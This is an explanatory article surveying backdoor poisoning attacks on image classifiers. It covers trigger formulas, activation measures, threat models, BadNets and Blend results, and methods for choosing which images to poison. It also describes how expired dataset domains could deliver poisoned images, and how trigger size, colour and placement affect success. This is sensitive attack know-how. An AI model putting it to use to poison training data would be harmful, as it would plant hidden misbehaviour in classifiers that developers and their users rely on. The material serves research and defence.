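# Backdoor Poisoning of Image Classifiers: Choosing a Minimal Trigger from Network Activations

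## What a backdoor in an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as a kind of animal or a type of traffic sign. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the classifier output a label an attacker chose in advance, called the target class, when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the picture. On ordinary pictures, the classifier is correct about as often as any other. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe a classifier for horses, dogs and cats. It labels the animals correctly unless the image contains a golden star, in which case it outputs "dog" whatever the animal.

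Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means slipping doctored images into the classifier's training data. Researchers published the earliest attacks of this kind in 2017. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the normal routine, in which a developer tests the finished model on images held back from training and deploys it if it labels enough of them correctly. Those images do not contain the trigger, so the test never sets off the backdoor.

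### Images, layers and activations

A digital colour image is an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (Schulth, Berghoff and Neu, 2022) uses a public collection of more than 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs, all scaled to 32 by 32 pixels. Each image is therefore 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers, and the classifier assigns it one of 43 labels.

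A neural network does this in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The unit that produces one of these numbers is a neuron, and the number it outputs for a given image is its activation. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The output is a map of numbers that are high where the local patch fits the weights and low elsewhere. A grid of weights and its map are together called a channel, and the channel's activation is the whole map.

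The final layer produces one score per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer just before, called the penultimate layer, plus a constant. These activations, typically a few hundred numbers, therefore serve as the network's summary of the image.

To train the network, the developer collects labelled images and picks a loss function, which measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels. An optimisation algorithm then changes the weights in small steps to reduce the total loss over all the training images. Relying on a real feature of dogs lowers the loss, but so does relying on a sticker that happens to accompany the label "dog", so the procedure cannot distinguish between them.

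### The formal definition

Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y for its correct label and t for the target class. A perfect backdoor would satisfy two conditions:

f(x) = y for every clean image x

f(T(x)) = t for every image x to which someone has added the trigger

T is the function that adds the trigger. For a trigger that covers part of the picture, the standard formula is

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

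Δ (delta) is the pattern, an array of the same size as the image. The trigger mask m is 1 at the pixels the trigger may change and 0 everywhere else, so 1 − m is the reverse. The sign ⊙ means multiplication position by position. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) uses a mask with one entry per pixel position, which applies to all three colours. The formula returns the pattern's pixel where m is 1 and the original pixel everywhere else.

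For example, the trigger could be a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of a 32 by 32 traffic sign image. The mask then has nine ones and 1,015 zeros. Δ is 255 for red, green and blue at those nine positions, and its values elsewhere have no effect. Adding the trigger changes at most 27 of the image's 3,072 numbers.

If the mask can also take values between 0 and 1, the formula covers faint, partly transparent triggers. With m = 0.2, a pixel of value 100 under a pattern of value 200 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition that blended a pair of black-framed glasses into photographs at this strength. Some triggers do not fit the formula. One attack in their survey slightly warps the whole image, moving pixels instead of blending in a pattern. T is then a different function, but the two conditions on f stay the same.

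*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, defines a backdoor as unexpected behaviour that appears if and only if the trigger is present. This excludes some related attacks. If someone mislabels photographs of Barack Obama so that a network identifies him as Bill Gates, the network is poisoned but has no backdoor under this definition, because there is no pattern to add to other faces. Cinà and colleagues similarly distinguish a backdoor, which works on any image that carries the trigger, from indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, and targeted poisoning, which changes the label of a particular image.

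### Measuring a backdoor

Real networks meet the two conditions only approximately, so researchers report how often each one holds. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class when the trigger is added.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate over the whole test set, including images that already belong to the target class. With ten classes of equal size, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would then score 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude those images, so the same classifier scores zero. Schulth and colleagues also compute the rate for each class, since a trigger may work on one kind of sign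 and fail on another, and an average can hide the difference.

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. BadNets, the 2017 attack that most later work builds on, reached an attack success rate above 99% on handwritten digits at a poisoning rate of 10%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.17%.

Papers use different totals when they report the percentage of images poisoned. If an attacker alters 500 images in a training set of 50,000, divided equally into ten classes, the poisoning rate is 1%. If all 500 belong to the target class, they make up 10% of that class. The difference matters most for clean-label poisoning, which leaves every label correct and so must use images already in the target class. (Dirty-label poisoning takes images from other classes and changes their labels to the target.) Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, give both figures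 for clean-label attacks. Schulth and colleagues give percentages of the poisoned class alone, so their "2%" is far less than 2% of the full training set.

### Trigger-activated change

These metrics measure only the classifier's outputs. To find which parts of the network respond to the trigger, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure called trigger-activated change in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. They run the same test images through the network with and without the trigger, then average the difference in each channel's activation. If a channel averages 0.4 on the clean images and 3.1 on the triggered ones, its trigger-activated change is 2.7. A channel that goes from 1.9 to 2.0 has a change of 0.1, so the trigger hardly affects it.

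Plain subtraction of this kind is the version that Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use. Zheng and colleagues' original formula is a little different:

TAC(k) = (1/N) × Σ ‖F_k(x) − F_k(T(x))‖

F_k(x) is the map that channel k outputs for image x, N is the number of images, and the sum runs over all of them. The double bars stand for the size of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every position in the map.

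The two versions can disagree. If the trigger raises a single-number channel by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the signed average is 0 and Zheng and colleagues' figure is 2. Their version detects a change in either direction. It also tends to grow with the size of the map, so it is safer for comparing channels within a layer than across layers. The signed version keeps the direction, which one needs to work out the effect on the class scores.

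That effect is easiest to follow in the penultimate layer, which Iwahana and colleagues analyze. Suppose the channel that rises by 2.7 is in that layer, and the final layer gives it a weight of 2 for the target class and 0 for all the others. The trigger then adds 5.4 to the target's score. With softmax, the function classifiers usually use to convert scores to probabilities, an extra 5.4 multiplies the odds of the target class against any other class by e^5.4, or about 220. A change in a single channel can therefore outweigh most of what the rest of the network has extracted from the picture.

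Zheng and colleagues found such channels in a backdoored network. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and implanted a BadNets backdoor. In some layers, a few channels had a trigger-activated change far above the rest. *UNIT* (2024) uses the same network and benchmark to compare activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. In the backdoored models, the triggered images produced much higher activations. In a clean model, the same kind of patch left the two distributions indistinguishable, so the strong response comes from the poisoned training and not from the patch alone. Because the comparison covers only neurons already identified as responsible for the backdoor, it does not show how many such neurons there are.

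Computing the measure requires both the trigger and the trained model. A defender with a suspect model normally doesn't have the trigger, which is why Zheng and colleagues say that trigger-activated change cannot itself serve as a defence. An attacker who only supplies data knows the trigger but must choose it before the victim's model exists.

### Who the attacker could be

How much an attacker can do depends on where they have access.

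A poison-only attacker can alter some of the training data and nothing else. Yang and colleagues describe this person as a malicious data contributor. The attacker could be a supplier of labelled images, or someone who posts doctored pictures online and waits for a developer to collect them. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. If the victim labels the data, the attacker can't choose the labels, so only clean-label poisoning is possible.

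An attacker who controls training can do much more than one who can only supply data. This attacker could be a contractor or cloud service to which a company outsourced training, a rogue employee, or, in a case that *SoK* (2025) includes, someone who trains their own backdoored model and releases it publicly. They can rewrite the loss function or choose which images the network processes together. One attack in Guo and colleagues' survey put ten poisoned images into every batch of 128, and they point out that an attacker who could only supply data couldn't do this. A high success rate obtained this way is weak evidence about what a poison-only attacker could achieve.

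Finally, an attacker can edit a finished model. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who modifies a model and posts an "improved" version online. Abbasi and colleagues add hardware attacks, which flip individual bits in the memory that stores the weights. Such edits may leave no trace in the training data, so inspecting the data may not reveal them. In 2022 Guo and colleagues set aside direct changes to the weights as inflexible and of limited interest. The 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues cites work in which flipping a single bit was enough to implant a backdoor.

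Whichever route the attacker takes, the trigger has to reach the model after deployment. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. NIST also considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world. The cases it documents involve Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and none of them used a trigger in an image. Cinà and colleagues mention a case involving images, in which extremists submitted photographs of wheeled ovens under an antisemitic label to corrupt Google's image search, but that attack relied on mislabelling and had no trigger.

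### Backdoors and adversarial examples

People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a normally trained model gets them wrong. An attacker could use a sticker on a stop sign in either case. NIST describes an experiment in which black and white stickers misled a road sign classifier that nobody had tampered with. In a backdoor attack, the sticker would work because the network had learned to respond to it.

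Wang and colleagues note that a backdoor has to be put into the model, whereas an adversarial attack can succeed without changing it. They also write that an adversarial modification is specific to one image, while the same trigger works on images of many classes. This second contrast is not true in general, because researchers have built universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to most images. NIST reports that these even carry over from one network architecture to another. Guo and colleagues describe an attack that uses such a perturbation as the trigger for a poisoned training set, so one pattern can be both an adversarial perturbation for a clean model and a trigger for a backdoored one.

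If a pattern already pushes images towards the target class in a clean model, some of the attack success rate is not due to the poisoning. Researchers can correct for this by training the same network on clean data, measuring the pattern's success rate on the test images, and subtracting it. The correction is likely to be small for a plain white square, but it could be large for a trigger optimised against a network's activations, because that optimisation can also produce an adversarial pattern.

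## How poisoned training images implant a trigger

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label any picture with a white square in its corner as an airplane. The victim will train the classifier on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. The attacker picks 150 photographs from the other nine classes, such as frogs, trucks and cats, pastes the square into each one, and changes its label to "airplane". This is a dirty-label attack at a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

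Let D be the clean training set and S the set of chosen images. With T and t as before, the victim receives

D′ = D, with every pair (x, y) in S replaced by (T(x), t)

*Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack this way. Other researchers add doctored copies and keep the originals, which makes the dataset slightly larger.

The developer downloads D′ and trains a network on it in the usual way. With batches of 128 images, about one batch in three contains a poisoned image. The model passes its ordinary tests, and the developer deploys it. The attacker can then make the model classify a frog as an airplane by adding a white square to the corner of the image.

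Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, ran a similar experiment with a small patch as the trigger and ResNet-18 as the victim's network. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as for a network trained on untouched data, and the attack success rate was 100%.

### Why ordinary training learns the pattern

The final layer of the network shows why so few images are enough. Each activation a in the penultimate layer has a weight that links it to the score for "airplane". With softmax and the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, a training step on one image changes that weight by

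+η × (1 − p) × a, if the image's label is "airplane"

−η × p × a, if it has any other label

Here p is the probability of "airplane" that the network currently gives the image, and η (eta) is a small step size.

Some channels respond to frog skin. About 17 of the 150 poisoned images are frogs, and each of them pushes such a channel's weight towards "airplane". The 4,983 clean frogs push it back. If the classifier gives every frog the same probability p of being an airplane, the pushes balance when 17 × (1 − p) = 4,983 × p. This gives p = 0.0034, so frog skin remains very weak evidence for an airplane.

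The white square is the only thing the poisoned images of frogs, trucks and cats have in common, and it predicts their new label perfectly. All 150 poisoned images increase the weight of a channel that responds to the square, and no clean image decreases it, because none contains the square. The weight keeps rising until the network gives the poisoned images a probability of "airplane" close to 1.

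This calculation treats each channel separately and ignores the earlier layers, where training also makes some filters respond to the square. But it explains why the trigger should be rare in clean data. If the training set also held 150 correctly labelled frogs, trucks and cats with the same square, the pushes would balance at p = 0.5.

A large network could instead memorise the 150 images one by one. The square would then have no effect on new pictures, and the attack success rate would be low.

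### The first attacks

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began with MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They tried two triggers in the bottom right corner: a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no clean image could weaken the link between trigger and label. They then copied a random share of the training images, added a trigger to each copy and changed its label.

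With the single pixel, they tested all 90 ways of making the network label one digit as another. In the worst case, the network failed to give the attacker's label on 0.09% of triggered images. In another version, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one, so that it labeled a 3 as a 4. This version has no single target class, but it also worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The network had learned to combine the trigger with what the picture showed, rather than only raise one class's score.

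Their other experiment used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs. The network had to find each sign and classify it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The researchers digitally pasted them onto stop signs and relabelled those as speed-limit signs. The resulting networks misclassified 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often.

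With the bomb sticker, average accuracy on clean signs fell only slightly, from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on the speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A developer who checked each class separately might have noticed this larger drop.

Gu and colleagues also found that some first-layer filters in the digit classifiers responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present. These neurons still responded to the sticker after the researchers retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with stickers, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that had never had a backdoor.

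The researchers then multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20. Accuracy dropped to 45.1% on stickered signs and to 68.3% on clean signs. This is better evidence than the activations alone, because it shows that the neurons help cause the errors.

In *BadNets*, however, the attacker trains the model. The researchers sometimes had to change the step size or batch size before training on the digits would converge, which an attacker who can only poison the data could not do. Four months later, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) described a weaker attacker, who knows neither the victim's network nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few images. The researchers attacked a face recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

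One of their attacks used five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph, labeled with another person's name. It succeeded in all ten trials, but it works only on that photograph and close variants of it, so it is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor that works on any image.

For a general trigger, they blended a pattern into the whole picture, which is the formula for T with the mask m set to the same small value at every pixel. They used two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise. With 115 poisoned images carrying the noise at a strength of 0.2, the attack success rate was 97% when the test images carried the noise at 0.5, and 54% when they carried it at 0.2. An attacker can thus keep the pattern faint in the training data, where someone might inspect it, and make it stronger at test time.

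Chen and colleagues also used glasses as triggers, since a person can wear them in front of a camera. With purple sunglasses pasted onto faces, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90%. Sunglasses that were faint in the training images and solid at test time did about as well. Large black-framed glasses, also faint in training and solid at test time, reached only 7% with 57 images. The researchers suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 images, every pair they tried exceeded 90%. Glasses other than those in the poisoned images never set off the backdoor, so the network had learned a particular pair.

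The 57 poisoned images are about 0.01% of this dataset. They make up roughly a tenth of the pictures labeled with the target's name, because the average person in the dataset has only about 470 images.

Real glasses were less reliable. The researchers photographed five volunteers wearing them, each from five angles. To test each volunteer, they poisoned the training set with photographs of the other four and some digitally edited faces. For two volunteers, 40 poisoned images were enough for the sunglasses to work in every photograph. For the other three, the sunglasses failed in some photographs even with 200 poisoned images.

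In a further test, the victim took a network that someone else had trained on clean faces and retrained only its last layer. The attack then needed 1,154 poisoned images to exceed 90% with the Hello Kitty pattern, but only 11 to reach 99.9% with the random noise. The earlier layers had not been trained on either pattern, so the difference must come from how strongly they already responded to each one. The number of poisoned images an attacker needs therefore depends on the pattern and on the network's existing activations.

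### How few images are enough

The two 2017 triggers, now usually called BadNets and Blend, are still the standard comparison for new attacks. Tajalli and colleagues tested both on ResNet-18 at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 images in 200 classes. Imagenette has about 9,400 larger photographs in ten classes that are easy to tell apart. The table gives the attack success rates.

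| Dataset | Poisoned images at 0.3% | BadNets, 5% | BadNets, 0.3% | Blend, 5% | Blend, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 88.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 300 | 99.97% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 84.2% |
| Imagenette | about 28 | 100% | 86.7% | 98.9% | 73.5% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attacks nearly always work, so it is hard to tell a good trigger from a mediocre one. At 0.3%, the patch does better than the blended pattern on every dataset.

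Both attacks are weakest on Imagenette. One likely reason is that 0.3% of this small dataset is only about 28 images. The number of poisoned images may matter more than their share, but the datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, so the table is not enough to confirm this.

With budgets this small, an attack's success also depends partly on chance, so a single run gives little information about how well the attack works. Yang and colleagues repeated a BadNets attack on Imagenette five times, each time with 23 randomly chosen images. The success rate averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of almost 15 percentage points.

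### Clean-label poisoning

Someone inspecting the training data may notice a frog labeled "airplane". Clean-label poisoning avoids this by using only images already in the target class.

It is also much harder to make work. By the weight formula, each poisoned image increases the weight of the square's channel in proportion to 1 − p. A frog labelled "airplane" starts with p near 0, so it increases the weight strongly. An ordinary airplane soon has p near 1, because the network recognises its wings and the sky behind it. The image then adds almost nothing to the weight, so training does little to teach the network the square.

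The results fit this account. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu, et al., 2025) added a BadNets trigger to 250 randomly chosen images of CIFAR-10's target class, which is 5% of that class and 0.5% of the training set. The attack success rate on ResNet-18 was 31%, rising to 78% with 1,000 images. The dirty-label attack of Tajalli and colleagues reached 100% with 150 images.

The attack's success also depends on the victim's network, which a poison-only attacker does not know in advance. When Nguyen and colleagues used the same 250-image budget against VGG19, another standard network, random choice gave a 63% success rate, about twice the rate on ResNet-18.

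The size of the target class also limits how many images a clean-label attacker can poison. In CIFAR-100, each class has 500 training images, so the limit is 1% of the training set. Tajalli and colleagues tested two clean-label attacks, Narcissus and Grond, that optimise the trigger in advance. On CIFAR-100 they poisoned 0.7% of the training set, which is 70% of the target class, but the attacks reached only 71% and 59%. High clean-label results on one benchmark also don't reliably carry over to another. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Narcissus reached 98.9% on CIFAR-10 but only 13.6% on Imagenette.

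### Why some images are more useful to poison

If clean-label poisoning is weak because the network already recognises the images, images that are harder to classify should work better. For an airplane photographed from an odd angle against a brown hillside, p stays low for longer, and the square then offers an easier way to reduce the loss.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea. They ranked the target class's images by difficulty and found that the success rate rose as they poisoned harder images. That ranking required a network trained on all the classes, but their attacker supplies data for only one class and never sees the others, like a contractor who photographs one plant species for a plant classifier. They therefore used a publicly available pretrained network to summarise each image, and chose the images least similar to their nearest neighbours in the class. With 250 images on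 CIFAR-10, this raised the BadNets success rate from 31% to as much as 90%.

The clearest comparison used Narcissus with only 25 poisoned images. The attack's success rate was 13% with easy images, 56% with randomly chosen ones and 90% with hard ones. The trigger and the number of images were the same each time, so the choice of images must account for the gap.

Selecting which images to poison does not make every attack effective. On the German traffic sign dataset, a clean-label BadNets trigger on ResNet-18 succeeded about 6% of the time with randomly chosen images. The best selection method raised this to 21%, but only when the attacker poisoned a fifth of the target class.

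Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, found a similar benefit using a different measure of difficulty. They counted how often a network in training classifies an image correctly and later gets it wrong, and considered which wrong classes the network confused it with. With 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the success rate of a clean-label BadNets attack rose from 37% with random images to 82% with images selected this way. The success rate of a much fainter trigger, which slightly reduces the number of shades of blue, rose from 1% to 83%.

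For the same 500 random images and the same type of trigger, Nguyen and colleagues report 45% and Wu and colleagues report 37%. With a blended trigger, they report 38% and 53%, respectively. Details of the trigger and the training can evidently change a result by 15 points, so small differences between papers mean little.

Choosing images for a dirty-label attack is a different problem because every poisoned image has the wrong label, so nearly all of them strongly affect the square's weight at first. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier selection methods needed 47% to 75% as many poisoned images as random selection to be equally effective. Those methods first run the attack on a surrogate model and can lose their advantage if the victim's model is trained differently.

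Li and colleagues looked instead at how much the trigger changes a pretrained network's summary of each image. If the summary changes very little, a poisoned frog's summary is almost identical to a clean frog's, but its label is different, and only the trigger can explain the different label. They expected such images to be the most useful. On CIFAR-10, the 500 images whose summaries changed least worked better than the 500 whose summaries changed most, but both sets did worse than 500 random images. The best set was a random 500 from the 5,000 whose summaries changed least. The researchers concluded that the 500 with the smallest changes were too similar to one another.

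*Diversity Matters* chooses a varied set of images to poison. Yang and colleagues use a pretrained network to extract features from every image outside the target class, then group the images by those features into as many clusters as there are images to poison. They choose the image closest to the centre of each cluster. The choice doesn't depend on the trigger or the victim's network.

On CIFAR-10, they poisoned only 20 images, or 0.04% of the training set. The BadNets success rate averaged 98.3% over five runs, compared with 81.2% for random choice and 91.1% for the best of five other selection methods. On Imagenette, poisoning 23 images gave 96.1%, compared with 68.3% for random choice. Their method also had the highest average in the other four dataset and trigger combinations they tested.

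Two of their controls help to explain the gain. When they kept the clusters but took a random image from each, the success rate fell by 7 points, so choosing typical images helps. When they spread the images out to cover even the most unusual pictures, the rate fell to about 51%. This is the opposite of the clean-label case, where unusual images are best. A dirty-label attacker probably doesn't need hard images, because the wrong label already makes them hard, but does need the network to learn the trigger on the kinds of picture it will appear in later.

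The figure of 20 images comes from tests in which the target class was "airplane". With "frog" as the target, random choice succeeded only about 45% of the time and the clustering method about 89%. The clustering method's success rate also fell to 90% when the victim used a transformer, a different type of network, and to between 86% and 92% with a different optimisation algorithm. Even so, a few dozen well-chosen images are enough for a simple trigger on these benchmarks.

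### Getting images into a real training set

All these experiments assume that the attacker's images reach the training set. Chen and colleagues imagine an insider, and point out that one compromised member of a data collection team could add 50 images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that an outsider could also get images into a training set.

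Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a label, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the websites close and their domain names go up for sale, so a buyer can put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

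The buyer cannot change the captions or labels, because those are in the published list. But the buyer can still replace an image with one that doesn't match its label, so the result can resemble dirty-label poisoning.

Three of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined contain faces labelled with people's names, so they are the closest to the training data of the classifiers described here. For one, FaceScrub, $1,000 would have bought at least 0.61% of about 100,000 images, or roughly 600. In the 2017 face recognition experiments, 57 images were enough, but they all had the same name. The 600 would be spread over many people, so an attacker might not find enough images of any one target.

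To learn whether anyone still downloads these lists, the researchers bought several expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images, so they did not poison anyone's data.

They also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it that matches pictures with text. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified one picture they had chosen in advance. This was targeted poisoning without a trigger, so the experiment is stronger evidence that poisoned images can be delivered this way than that they can implant a backdoor.

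The domain trick has a simple defence. The publisher of the list can include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes, and the download program can reject any image that doesn't match its hash. However, this also rejects images that a website has only resized. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the original study added such checks after the researchers warned them, but several newer datasets came out without them. The prices and shares date from 2022 and 2023 and may have changed since.

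The sources consulted here document no real attack that implanted a trigger in an image classifier. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for pictures that had changed on domains with new owners. They found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) presents four prominent cases of data poisoning: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, the web-scale study just described, a Russian-linked network that plants content where language models may collect it, and a research study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin. None of them involves a trigger in an image classifier, and neither do the incidents that NIST lists. Such attacks may have gone unnoticed, since a successful backdoor would leave the model's ordinary test results unchanged.

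## What a small trigger gains and costs

A trigger can be small in the number of pixels it changes, the total change it makes to the image, the most it changes any single pixel, or how noticeable it is to people. A white square in the corner can cover few pixels but change them a lot, which affects both how easily a network learns it and how easily someone finds it.

### Measuring the size of a trigger

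Put the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and list the changes that the trigger makes to an image, T(x) − x. For a 32 by 32 colour image the list has 3,072 entries. There are four common measures:

- ℓ0 is the number of entries that are not zero, though researchers often count pixels instead.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
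- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, ignoring its sign.

A 3 by 3 patch covers 0.88% of a 32 by 32 image and 0.018% of a 224 by 224 image, so its ℓ0 size is tiny. But if the patch is white and the pixels underneath were black, its ℓ∞ size is 1, the maximum possible. The table compares this patch with a faint change that raises every value by 2/255.

| Change | Pixels changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
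| White patch on black, 32 × 32 image | 9 | 27 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Every value raised by 2/255, 32 × 32 image | 1,024 | 24 | 0.43 | 0.008 |
| White patch on black, 224 × 224 image | 9 | 27 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Every value raised by 2/255, 224 × 224 image | 50,176 | 1,181 | 3.0 | 0.008 |

On the small image, the patch and the faint change have nearly the same ℓ1 norm, but the patch's ℓ2 norm is twelve times as large. On the large image, the faint change has over 40 times the patch's ℓ1 norm, although nobody would see it.

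Two other measures are meant to reflect what people notice. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows across the two images, and is 1 if they are identical. LPIPS measures the distance between a pretrained network's activations on the two images, and is 0 if they are identical. Both average over the whole picture, so a small patch can have little effect on either score. On Imagenette, Tajalli and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.981 both for the BadNets patch, which is visible to anyone who looks at the corner it is in, and for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. The patch's ℓ∞ was 0.88 and WaNet's was 0.19.

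### Why attackers want a small trigger

A small trigger is more likely to go unnoticed, both when people inspect the training data and later in use. A small patch is also easier to place. A sticker has to fit on a stop sign, and drivers would notice if it covered most of the sign.

A trigger that covers few pixels may also interfere less with the features the classifier normally uses, since it leaves most of the object visible. Making a trigger faint does not have this advantage. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, put a square in the corner of MNIST digits and varied its brightness. With a pixel value of 3 out of 255, clean accuracy was 89% and the attack success rate was 91%. With a value of 30, both were 99%. On CIFAR-10, raising the value from 15 to 30 increased clean accuracy from 90% to 93% and the success rate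 from 87% to 99%.

This is probably because a frog image with an almost invisible square is nearly identical to a clean one but has a different label. The network trains on contradictory examples and misclassifies some clean images. A brighter square lets it distinguish poisoned images from clean ones.

### How size, position and colour affect success

In the most systematic study of patches, *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification*, Abad and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 backdoored models with dirty-label poisoning. The trigger was a square with sides 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's, covering 0.16%, 0.36% or 0.64% of its area. They made the square black, white or a randomly chosen green, placed it in a corner or in the middle, and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images. They tested four standard networks (AlexNet,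 GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Trigger size mattered more than the poisoning rate. In one test on ResNet-152 with 1% of the images poisoned, enlarging a black corner square from 6% to 8% raised the attack success rate from 40% to more than 90%. With the square in another corner, enlarging it raised the success rate on GoogLeNet from around 10% to more than 80%. With the largest square, the poisoning rate made almost no difference. The comparison is reasonably fair because the square's area and the poisoning rate both varied by a factor of four.

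No position was best on every dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, squares smaller than 8% generally did worse in the middle than in the corners, while the position of an 8% square hardly mattered. On Tiny-ImageNet, squares in the middle worked, but most squares in the corners had a success rate near zero. The researchers suggest that this is because the objects in Tiny-ImageNet are often off-centre.

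Squares worked better in colours that stood out from the image. Black squares in the corners of MNIST digits mostly failed because those corners are already black. On CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attack's success rate on GoogLeNet was about 10% with a 4% black square and almost 90% with a white one. The white square was also in a different corner, but the researchers report the same advantage for white when the corner was unchanged.

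Koffas had already found in a 2021 master's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, that larger triggers did better in almost all cases, in text and sound as well as images, and that the effect of position depended on the network. Koffas also worked on the 2023 study, so the two are not fully independent.

The 2023 results come from transfer learning. The researchers took networks pretrained on a large photo collection and retrained little more than the last layer, except in AlexNet, where they retrained the last three. When they retrained only AlexNet's last layer, the success rate was close to zero. With so little retraining, success depends on how strongly the existing activations respond to the trigger, as in the 2017 face recognition test, which retrained only the last layer. The BadNets experiments trained networks from scratch, and a single bright pixel was enough. It covered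 0.13% of the image, less than the smallest square here, although those attacks used a higher poisoning rate. The failures of the 4% squares are therefore better evidence about retrained networks than about small patches in general.

### Moving, resizing and photographing the trigger

A backdoor can also fail if the trigger's position or appearance changes slightly at test time. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel black and grey square in the corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels in the test images cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also reduced the rate sharply, while brightening them had no effect.

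Shrinking the whole test image slightly and padding it back to its original size reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 1.6% on VGG-19 and 1.5% on ResNet-34. Clean accuracy fell by 4.3 and 2.7 percentage points, respectively. Flipping the image left to right reduced the success rate about as much and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

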